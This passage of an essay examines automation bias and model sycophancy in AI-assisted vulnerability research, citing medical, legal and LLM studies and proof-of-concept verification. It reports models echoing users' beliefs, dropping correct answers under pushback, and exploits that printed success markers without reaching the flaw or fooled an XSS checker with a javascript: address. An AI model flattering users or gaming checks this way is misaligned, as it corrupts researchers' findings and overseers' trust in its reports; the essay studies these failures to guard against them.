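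Part of their advantage may come from skill at reading mammograms rather than resistance to advice. Every mammogram came with a rating, so nobody knows how often each group would have misjudged the same 12 without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

Experience made a significant difference when the AI rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' measure of bias toward the AI's rating, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The closest equivalents to this AI error in vulnerability research are false positives, which xclow3n and Traxler describe catching.

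### Cancers the AI did not mark

A pilot study of mammography, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, is a closer comparison for missed flaws. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten mammography readers examined 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers typically caught 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% when using the tool.

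The readers seemed much better at handling false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, they cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Chen's team suggests that readers may dismiss false marks, and advises vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers.

But the readers may have cleared more healthy cases by following the tool rather than overruling it. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100 and displayed marks with scores as low as 10. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone. With the tool, which marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two did. The low scores could have reassured readers. The readers might also have become less willing to call anything suspicious by the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers.

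Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers scrutinised the cancers the tool missed slightly less when they used it. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. This difference alone seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

If so, the psychologists' argument about attention is incomplete. Reassurance might affect how an expert interprets `second_caller` even after she opens it. But the fixation rate doesn't show whether a reader's gaze ever reached the tumour, so the evidence is only suggestive. The study also had no novices for comparison, so it supports only the conclusion that these readers weren't immune.

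### Doctors who knew that models make mistakes

Doctors have shown a similar weakness with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

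Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each of those cases. Physicians given the erroneous advice also got the leading diagnosis right less often, with an adjusted difference of 18 percentage points.

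About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors. The averages may therefore include physicians who never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did could be larger.

The trial shows that these physicians were not immune, but it had no novices, so it can't show whether the physicians were less affected than novices would have been. It also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course might still have reduced the harm, though it plainly did not make people safe.

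*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a coloured warning light and a score for each recommendation. The score came from ratings by three other models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

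The cues could have worked by directing physicians to the recommendations they needed to examine, which they then judged using their medical knowledge. This would fit the idea that knowledge helps only where a person directs attention. But a red light also suggests that the recommendation is wrong, so physicians might simply have followed the cues, which happened to be more reliable than the recommendations.

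Explanations didn't clearly protect doctors either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, which was not a significant improvement.

Wider reviews mostly agree with the mammography results on experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that earlier reviews similarly concluded that experience may reduce overreliance, but experienced users still show it.

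### Estate agents and judges

The claim that experts are affected as much as non-experts has more support in research on anchoring. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to tour a house and estimate its value. Both groups gave higher estimates when they saw a higher listing price.

Later papers cite the experiment for conflicting conclusions. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) lists it among studies in which professional experience did not reduce anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) cites it when raising the possibility that professionals are less susceptible than laypeople. The listing price influenced both professionals and laypeople in the experiment, which is evidence that expertise does not make people immune to anchoring.

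Psychologists often measure the size of the effect with an index:

anchoring index = (average estimate with high anchor − average estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of zero means the anchor had no effect, and 100% means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with real estate agents and students, the agents' index was 67%. At that level, if two groups of agents saw listing prices £100,000 apart for the same house, their average estimates would differ by £67,000. Some of this effect may be sensible, since an asking price is usually some evidence of a house's value.

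Appraisers do not always follow an anchor this closely. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, gave some appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert. Their own valuations moved toward it, but not significantly. Experts may also judge the anchor itself. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* notes that more precise prices pull amateurs more strongly, but an extremely precise price, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts.

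Judges' sentences also move toward a number that someone else suggests. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges read about a crime and considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, which is about 36% of the gap between the two demands (the anchoring index). The demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, so the judges had little reason to treat it as expert advice.

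*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the same team, tested whether legal professionals would be influenced by a number they knew was random. As Englich recounts, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a sentencing demand of three or nine months on probation and learned that the number was random. Those who saw the nine-month demand still gave longer sentences.

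In another of the experiments, junior lawyers rather than experienced judges produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. Of these lawyers, 79% said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it influenced their sentences, apparently without their noticing.

Englich writes that experienced judges in this research differed from junior lawyers only in feeling much more certain of their equally biased decisions. Experienced programmers in the code review experiment were also more confident, but they did not find significantly more of the planted issues. Experts who feel certain may see little reason to recheck their conclusions.

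*Playing dice with criminal sentences* also found that arguments for the defendant's guilt came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand. The bias may arise because people who consider whether an anchor could be right think of evidence that supports it, much as the invented researcher opened the one caller that matched the summary.

The evidence for equal susceptibility is weaker than Englich's conclusion implies. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants in total. In studies with a control group, anchors moved judgments by 0.58 standard deviations, a substantial effect. But the researchers found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects how strongly people anchor.

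The dice experiment may be an unusual case. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large effect overall but a smaller effect or none when the anchor is a random number. This exception matters less for vulnerability research, because a model's severity score is not random and a researcher has some reason to take it seriously.

Results on expertise also conflict outside the law. Mayer's 2025 conference talk, *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, notes that studies have found experts to be less, equally and even more affected by anchors than novices. Mayer gave participants different levels of expertise before an estimation task, and greater expertise reduced anchoring. This design avoids comparing novices with established experts, who also differ from them in age, confidence and much else, but expertise acquired in a laboratory is very different from expertise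 built over 13 years in court.

### How far this applies to vulnerability research

Vulnerability researchers have a large advantage over these professionals because they can often test a claim by running the code. A radiologist may have to wait for a biopsy or years of follow-up to find out whether a reading of a mammogram was correct. Romeo and Conti report that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is harder to verify. A researcher who can check a claim in minutes should therefore be harder to mislead than an equally skilled radiologist.

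Sentencing is an even less direct comparison, because no test can establish that seven months was the correct sentence. It is more like scoring a flaw's severity than deciding whether the flaw exists.

The researcher's advantage is smaller when a model classifies code as safe. Running the program can confirm a suspected overflow in `store`, but a few harmless runs don't show that every caller limits `n`, and a reassured researcher may not run the program at all.

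Experience may not correct this, because people learn mainly from mistakes they hear about. A researcher who reports a false positive usually finds out when the maintainers reject it, but if she wrongly crosses `store` off her list, she will probably hear nothing. After twenty years of this work, a researcher could be much better at recognising false findings than at questioning a wrong assurance that code is safe.

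This argument is based on how the work is organised, and nobody seems to have tested it on vulnerability researchers. The mammography results are consistent with it, but they also suggest that feedback alone isn't enough. Radiologists sometimes learn about a missed cancer when the patient returns, but Chen's readers still caught far fewer of the cancers that the tool had not marked.

The advice in these experiments was often wrong, which makes the comparison with security researchers harder. It was wrong 30% of the time in the later part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and 50% of the time for the physicians who received altered recommendations. Romeo and Conti report that people check a system less critically when they believe it is highly reliable. Security researchers whose model is nearly always right might therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes than these doctors did, although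 there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

Newer models could supply some of the missing feedback. A researcher could regularly run them over her old targets, as some of Ptacek's contacts have done. If she had also kept notes on why she dismissed each function, she could find out which reassurances had misled her, at least for the flaws the newer models can find.

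## Whether models echo a researcher's hypothesis and give way under pushback

In most of the experiments with doctors and judges, the advice was the same whatever the expert believed, but a language model's answer can depend on what the researcher has just told it. To decide how much weight to give the model's agreement, she needs to know how likely it would have been to agree if she had been wrong.

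### Why training can reward agreement

Developers train most assistants partly on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with users.

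*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people tended to prefer answers matching their own beliefs. Sharma and colleagues used comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which people chose between two answers. They described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices.

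More recent work supports this explanation less strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three sets of comparisons, including the one from Anthropic. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human preferences therefore seem to reward agreement in some kinds of conversation but not others.

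A company could also benefit from a sycophantic model even if nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) argues this mathematically for a company that wants its model to look reliable to users who are unsure how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, they are less likely to catch errors in answers close to their own views. When the company advertises high enough accuracy, this checking pattern alone makes a sycophantic model its best choice. The incentive fades as the model's real accuracy approaches the advertised figure.

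This is a theory about incentives, and it doesn't show that any existing model became sycophantic this way. But the assumption about checking probably fits many vulnerability researchers, who go back to the code when an answer contradicts their suspicion and move on when it confirms it.

### How recent models score

Models from 2025 and earlier often gave way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two measurements. In the first, models from seven families agreed with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average when users made simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X". The second, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions called SycEval, found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. Models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases, but this is the kind of change that would make a researcher miss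 a real vulnerability.

Newer models seem to have improved, but unevenly. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company's own report on how it tested the model, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. The card qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which appear to be the opposite fault. A model that found something wrong with every idea would be no more useful for a second opinion than a sycophantic one.

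*TrussTutor-Bench* (October 2026) tested models on statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces in structures at rest. Each model received a student's correct solution along with a question asserting that the work was wrong. The models differed more in how well they resisted this false claim than in how well they solved the problems. In the clearest cases of sycophancy, a model solved a problem by itself and then rejected a correct solution to the same problem because the student doubted it. (The raw failure counts exaggerate sycophancy in weaker models, which may have rejected some solutions because they couldn't solve the problem.)

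*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (June 2026) found that every model lost accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer, and that strong reasoning gave only limited protection. In one version of the test, the suggestion came with a justification taken from another model's genuine mistake. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant.

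That version resembles a common way of checking findings. Carlini's procedure, for example, gives each of Claude's vulnerability reports back to Claude for verification. A false report is also a plausible justification written by a model, so the second check may be less independent than it looks. How independent it is will depend on the model and the instructions, and a model has more to check against in code than in an exercise about dice.

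These scores don't show exactly how a model will respond to a researcher's doubts about a finding. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that sycophancy benchmarks fix in advance the number of turns, the wording of the user's objection, and whether the user names another answer. It also cites work showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question rather than making an assertion. A model that keeps its answer when asked "are you sure?" could therefore still abandon it when told "I think the callers check this".

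### What context does to a verdict on code

*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how models respond when a prompt asserts a conclusion about code. Code smells are signs of poor design, such as an overlong method, and are not usually security flaws. The researchers asked two models to rate the same pieces of code with a neutral prompt and with three prompts asserting that the code was clean. Between 38% and 73% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, the smell and the prompt.

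These figures are hard to interpret. The highest came from Qwen2.5-Coder looking for "feature envy", a smell in which a method depends too heavily on another class. Each of the three prompts changed exactly 127 of its 175 verdicts (72.57%), and it found none of the real cases, so it had apparently answered "none" every time. About 18% of the code in the study contained a smell. If the same share of these 175 pieces did, about 32 had a smell, so at least 95 of the 127 changes replaced a false alarm with a correct answer.

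A model that always answers "none" is useless even if its accuracy goes up. But a high flip rate doesn't mean agreement made most of the answers worse. The prompts also told the models to assign a rating of "none", so some of the apparent sycophancy may have been the models following instructions. Both models were small enough to run on an old graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and current frontier models may behave very differently.

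In the same study, Llama 3.1 still found half of the overlong methods when the user claimed to be "100% confident" that the code was clean, but only 4% when the prompt said that the code had passed a static analyser (a program that checks code without running it). For this model at least, the apparently objective tool report lowered detection more than the user's opinion did for all four code smells.

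In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (June 2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues tested eight models on finding security flaws. They kept each function the same and changed only the text around it. Some prompts differed in framing, meaning what the model was told to look for or what was said to be at stake. Others included the verdict of an earlier analysis. The researchers compared how many real vulnerabilities the models found in alarming and reassuring contexts.

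The gap averaged 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for a prior verdict, as a share of what each model found with a neutral prompt. If a model found 60 of 100 vulnerabilities with a neutral prompt, a 33.2% gap would mean it found about 20 more with alarming wording than with reassuring wording. A researcher who asks a model to find violations of secure coding rules may therefore get a different verdict on the same code than one who asks it to confirm that a function follows them.

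The context made models more or less likely to report a flaw, but no better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. When a model flagged more of the vulnerable functions, it also flagged more of the safe ones, by about the same number of percentage points. Precision, the share of "vulnerable" verdicts that were correct, stayed between 49% and 55% in every condition. Half of the functions in that test were vulnerable, so random flagging would have achieved about 50%.

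Some verdicts were correct for the wrong reason. In one condition, GPT-5.2 changed its answer from safe to vulnerable on nine functions that were vulnerable. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five. One function could crash because it never validated its input, but the model reported a nonexistent dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid). A researcher might think this answer confirmed her suspicion and then waste hours on the pointer.

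A prior verdict can be a legitimate reason to look harder, but looking harder at safe code should not turn up more vulnerabilities. Shahriar and colleagues therefore take the rise in false positives as evidence that models were using the context as a shortcut. The models also responded in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more C and C++ vulnerabilities when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when told it was marked safe, while GPT-5.2 detected nine points fewer. A researcher therefore can't use the same rule to correct for context in every model.

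The test was hard because the safe functions were repaired copies of the vulnerable ones, and each model saw a single function and could give only a ten-word explanation. An agent that can read the function's callers and run the program has better ways to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

### Assurances and alarms

Models accept some false claims about code more readily than others. For *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao wrote a static analyser that listed the risky operations in a function, the checks that protected them and any missing checks. For some functions, they replaced the analyser's true notes with false ones. A false assurance listed a missing check as present, and a false alarm listed an existing check as missing. Anyone could refute either kind by reading the function.

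DeepSeek's chat model detected 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms instead improved its performance on repaired functions, raising the share it correctly cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%. The alarm apparently led the model to the right line, where it found the supposedly missing check.

Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Four of them detected significantly fewer vulnerabilities with false assurances, losing 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's eleven configurations. The effect of assurances varied between samples, though. On a later set of functions, the DeepSeek chat model lost only six points, which could have been chance. All the models came from four Chinese companies, and the seven newer ones ran with their reasoning mode switched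 off.

During an ordinary audit, the DeepSeek chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore usually detect a false assurance, but it often didn't check such claims during the audit. Parasuraman and Manzey make a similar argument about people's attention.

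On 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 cases and every false assurance in 36. This difference may be partly because confirming that a check is absent takes more work than finding one that exists.

The result of a small preliminary experiment in the same work also resembles the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues found among code reviewers. The model judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly without notes, but only five or six when it received the analyser's notes as a checklist, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

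These results complicate the idea that context only changes how readily a model reports flaws. Shahriar and colleagues' cues were about the function as a whole, whereas Liu and Gao's notes made specific claims that the model could check. If models treat a researcher's remarks as they treated those notes, telling a model that "the callers validate `n`" is riskier than telling it that "`second_caller` doesn't check `n`", because the second remark gives it a reason to open the relevant function.

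But a tool's note is not a user's opinion, and Shahriar and colleagues say they did not test sycophancy. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models change their vulnerability verdicts when someone objects without offering new evidence. Such a test would need both real and false findings to show whether a model gives up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones or gives up both at the same rate.

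### Examples chosen to fit a belief

A sycophantic model can mislead a researcher without saying anything false. Suppose 20 functions call `store`, and 19 of them check the length `n`. The researcher says she thinks the callers validate `n` and asks for some examples. A model that chooses examples to fit her view can show her only callers that do. These real examples make her more confident, even though the only caller that matters is the one that doesn't check `n`.

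Batista and Griffiths analyse this as a selection problem. They imagine a perfect Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She has some initial evidence, *d*₀, and uses it to assign each hypothesis *h* a probability. She picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by these probabilities, and tells it to the model.

If the model ignored her choice and drew its examples from the real world, her beliefs would gradually move toward whichever hypothesis predicted those examples best. A sycophantic model instead draws an example, *d*₁, from what her chosen hypothesis predicts. She doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the example had come from the world. On average, her beliefs end up where they started:

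E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The E stands for the average over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples the model might have given her. The result holds because the model now produces each example exactly as often as her existing beliefs predicted, so she gets the mix of support for each hypothesis that she expected. The calculation doesn't use the truth about the code, so the examples can't bring her closer to it.

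An individual's confidence can still rise a great deal. Imagine 100 researchers who each think there is a 30% chance that a flaw is real. Thirty tell the model that it is real and 70 tell it that it isn't. The model then gives each of them a long series of examples that support what they said. Thirty become almost certain that the flaw exists, and 70 that it doesn't. Their average belief is still 30%, and would be whether or not the flaw existed.

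This balance depends on people choosing hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 had told the model what they thought was more likely, they would all have become almost certain that there was no flaw. The argument also depends on people not knowing how the model chooses its examples, because a Bayesian who knew would give the examples no weight.

### An experiment with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 online participants that a hidden rule governed the numbers 2, 4, 6. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess at the rule, rated how likely they were to be right, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower in this kind of task, such as "numbers that go up by two".

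The researchers gave the model different instructions for different groups.

| Sequences that participants received | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the model with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

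People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default model. They also became far less confident, which was appropriate because most of them had started with a wrong guess and most never found the right one. The default model's users grew slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. The default model also did no better than the one in a fifth group, which Batista and Griffiths told to validate participants enthusiastically. In that group, 11.8% found the rule.

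Sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses helped less than random ones. The researchers' example of a contradicting sequence, 2-8-14, suggests why. It rules out "numbers that go up by two" but not "even numbers in ascending order", which is also wrong. If a model always contradicts the user, her guess still determines what she sees. For a vulnerability researcher, asking a model to argue against her finding may be less useful than having it examine the code without being told what she thinks.

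The gap between random sequences and the default model is too large to attribute to chance, although the comparison was exploratory. More people dropped out of the random group, but even if everyone who dropped out had failed, at least 25% of the group would have found the rule. Whether sequences fit or contradicted people's guesses made no statistically significant difference to how often people found the rule, but it did to how confident they were.

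Most participants finished in about five minutes, and little depended on their answers. They also could not try their own sequences, whereas a vulnerability researcher can open the twentieth caller or run the program. Expertise should help her think of these checks, but a series of real examples that fit her view gives her less reason to do them.

### How much a yes is worth

A likelihood ratio shows how much a model's agreement should change a researcher's mind. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

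likelihood ratio = P(model says yes | flaw is real) / P(model says yes | flaw is not real)

The researcher updates her belief by multiplying the odds that the flaw is real by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the answer doesn't change those odds.

In this invented example, a researcher has 100 suspected flaws, of which 30 are real, so she starts out 30% confident that each one is real. When she asks the model neutrally whether a flaw is real, it answers yes for 90% of the real flaws and 20% of the false ones. When she first says she thinks the flaw is real, it still answers yes for 90% of the real flaws, but also for 80% of the false ones.

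| | Yes to real flaws | Yes to false ones | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 27 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 4.5 | 66% |
| Researcher gives her view first | 27 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 1.125 | 33% |

A yes to the neutral question raises the researcher's belief that the flaw is real from 30% to 66%, but a yes after she has stated her view justifies raising it only to 33%. The model is equally good at confirming real flaws in both cases, and the two answers might be worded identically. If she treats the second yes like the first, she will think the flaw is twice as likely to be real as the evidence warrants.

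When the researcher states her view first, a "no" from the model also becomes less informative. After a neutral question, a "no" means the chance of a real flaw is about 5%. If the model says "no" after she has said she believes in the flaw, the chance is still about 18%. A "no" from an agreeable model is strong evidence against a flaw only if the model disagrees much more often when the user is wrong than when the user is right.

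The test by Shahriar and colleagues allows a rough estimate of real likelihood ratios. Because half of the functions were vulnerable, a precision of 49% to 55% corresponds to a ratio between about 0.96 and 1.22. A "vulnerable" verdict was therefore almost useless for identifying which of two nearly identical functions had the flaw, whatever the context. The ratio should be higher for an agent that can investigate further, and higher still for ordinary findings, where the safe code isn't a repaired copy of the vulnerable code.

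An expert's suspicions are more likely to be right to begin with. Suppose 70% of them are right and she tells the same model about them first. After a yes, the chance that she is right is about 72%. The model has added only two percentage points to her own accuracy, but it will seem accurate because 72% of the suspicions it confirms turn out to be real. An expert may therefore find it harder than a novice to notice that a model is echoing her, since more of the novice's ideas will end in failed proofs of concept and rejected reports.

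### When the model takes its answer back

The same reasoning applies when a model reverses its verdict under pushback. Suppose the researcher asks the neutral question and gets a yes, so there is a 66% chance that the flaw is real. She then asks "are you sure?", and the model retracts its answer. How she should revise the 66% depends on how often the model abandons right answers and how often it abandons wrong ones.

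Suppose the model abandons 40% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones under pushback. It then takes back about 11 of the 27 real flaws it confirmed and seven of the 14 false ones. About 61% of the retracted findings are therefore real, so the researcher's belief in a retracted finding should fall only from 66% to 61%. If she treats the reversal as a new "no" to a neutral question, her belief will fall to 5%, and she will probably drop the finding.

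The researcher also learns little when the model stands by its answer. With the same figures, about 70% of the findings it still defends are real. Asking "are you sure?" changes her confidence in a finding by only four or five percentage points whichever way the model responds, although one reply sounds like an admission of error and the other like a firm confirmation.

A model's reversal could even be evidence that its original answer was right. If the model dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones, as in the experiments in *Not One Belief*, the findings it retracted under pushback would be more likely to be real than the ones it kept.

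An objection that points to something in the code is different, because the model can check it. If a researcher says that `second_caller` passes an unchecked length, and the model opens the function and changes its verdict, she can open the function too. She then has a reason to change her mind that doesn't depend on how easily the model gives way.

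## Whether working proofs and changed procedures protect better than expertise

A researcher who opens `second_caller` and sees the unchecked length no longer relies on the model's opinion, but she still relies on her own reading of the code. A working proof of concept should remove that dependence too. If an overlong packet crashes the real program, the crash shows the bug is real, however persuasive the model's summary is. XBOW therefore wants to use tests rather than readers' judgment to determine which findings are real.

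Other safeguards leave the verdict to a person and change when or how that person consults the model. Researchers have tested only one of the procedures discussed below on experts, who were veterinary radiologists. The rest of the evidence comes from lay people or from models alone.

### How ordinary code can check a finding

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes how XBOW, where he works, decides whether an attack worked without relying on the model's judgment. The simplest method is to plant a flag, a long random string, somewhere an attacker should not be able to read, such as a private file on the server. An agent then attacks the application. If it returns the string, it has almost certainly found a way in, because nobody could guess it. A few lines of ordinary code can check that the two strings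 match.

When the testers can't plant anything, the agent has to supply evidence that code can replay. For a timing test like the one XBOW ran on Z-Push, the agent provides two requests that should make the database pause, one for a second and the other for five. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a victim's browser, the agent provides a web address, which XBOW's software opens in a browser to check for a pop-up message on the target's site.

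It takes expertise to design a check, though not to see whether a string came back or a reply took four seconds longer. The designer has to trade off accepting false claims against rejecting real flaws. For example, if an agent claims that it can read any file on a server, a check that accepts any request returning the server's password file will pass more false claims. A check that demands a script able to fetch whatever file the tester names will reject more real flaws. Letting the agent run commands and judge the results itself isn't enough. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine instead of the server's.

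XBOW used these methods on applications from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. It reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. Just over half of the reported flaws were cross-site scripting, but this is weak evidence of which flaws are common, because XBOW had sent the agents to look for a few kinds it knew how to check.

### Why rare flaws need a strict check

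Dolan-Gavitt justifies all this with a base-rate argument. Vulnerabilities are rare, so most alarms from even an accurate detector will be false. In an invented example, a model examines 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are real flaws. It flags 90% of the real ones and 5% of the rest. A proof check then passes 95% of the real findings and 1% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Share that are real |
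|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the model | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Passed by the proof check | 8.55 | 0.5 | 95% |

The model makes few mistakes on any single candidate, but 5% of 990 is far more than 90% of 10. Likelihood ratios give the same result. The model's flag has a ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a passed check has a ratio of 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds start at 1 to 99:

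(1/99) × 18 × 95 ≈ 17.3, or odds of about 17 to 1

The check is valuable mostly because it rarely passes a false finding. If it passed 10% of false findings instead of 1%, only 63% of the findings that passed would be real. This share hardly depends on how many real findings the check passes. If it passed only half of the real findings and still 1% of the false ones, 90% of those that passed would be real, but the whole process would miss more than half of the 10 flaws. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise few false positives for a tool that misses most flaws.

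The same arithmetic applies to an expert who checks the findings by reading them. To match the proof check, she would have to accept no more than about one in a hundred false findings. Nobody has measured this rate for vulnerability researchers. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong rating, so one in a hundred is a lot to expect from reading alone.

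The calculation also assumes that the check is as likely to catch a false finding that the model accepted as it is to catch any other. That is doubtful when the same model writes the proof, because the misunderstanding behind the finding can carry over into the proof.

### Proofs that only announced success

*Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) in Austria, argues that false positives do little harm if agents must supply a working proof, because the proof for a false finding "simply won't trigger an exploit". This is true only if something other than the proof determines whether an exploit took place.

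*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and a small open model to write exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each run allowed up to ten attempts. An exploit passed if it finished normally and printed an agreed success marker. In most runs, it also had to execute a line of code that an automated analysis had linked to the flaw.

Of 338 runs, 116 produced an exploit that passed. Gezgin and colleagues then compared the code each exploit had executed with the known location of the flaw, and found that only 65 had reached it. The other 51, or 44%, had reported success without running the vulnerable code.

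One exploit was supposed to attack a library that unpacks archives, but it attacked its own imitation of the unpacking code instead. Another was supposed to inject a command that would create a file, but it created the file through the library's normal functions. A third printed a success message even when its own test had failed. All 20 vulnerabilities were real, but the same shortcuts would also have appeared to prove a flaw that did not exist.

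Requiring the exploit to execute a particular line helped. With this requirement, 21 of the 64 exploits that passed had missed the flaw, compared with 30 of 52 without it. The instructions to the models also differed between the two conditions, so the line check may not explain all of the improvement. Reaching the vulnerable code is also a weaker standard than exploiting it. A harmless call can run the same line, so some of the other 65 may not have been exploits either.

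A checker therefore has to observe the target and ignore what the exploit reports about itself. The model must be unable to produce the success signal without a working exploit, which rules out a printed marker but allows a planted random string. Running the exploit against a repaired copy of the program is also useful. For `store`, the researcher could add the missing length check to `second_caller` and run the exploit again. If it still reports success, that result doesn't depend on the missing check.

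*Antiproof* (2026), a system for generating detectors and exploits, separates the roles in this way. Its instructions tell the agent to measure success only with a supplied script and state that "The oracle decides whether the target produced the expected signal." *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare's account of testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a looser arrangement. The model writes and runs code to trigger a suspected bug, and if the program does what the model expected, that counts as proof. By the standard suggested by Gezgin and colleagues' results, this is still a claim until something other than the model has checked it.

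Programs that check a model's proofs also have bugs. Dolan-Gavitt describes three times a model fooled his check for cross-site scripting. In one, the model supplied an address beginning with `javascript:`, which made the browser show the pop-up the check looked for without involving the target. Nobody had thought to check the type of address. Checks that used planted strings were more reliable because the strings are hard to predict.

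### What a proof leaves to judgment

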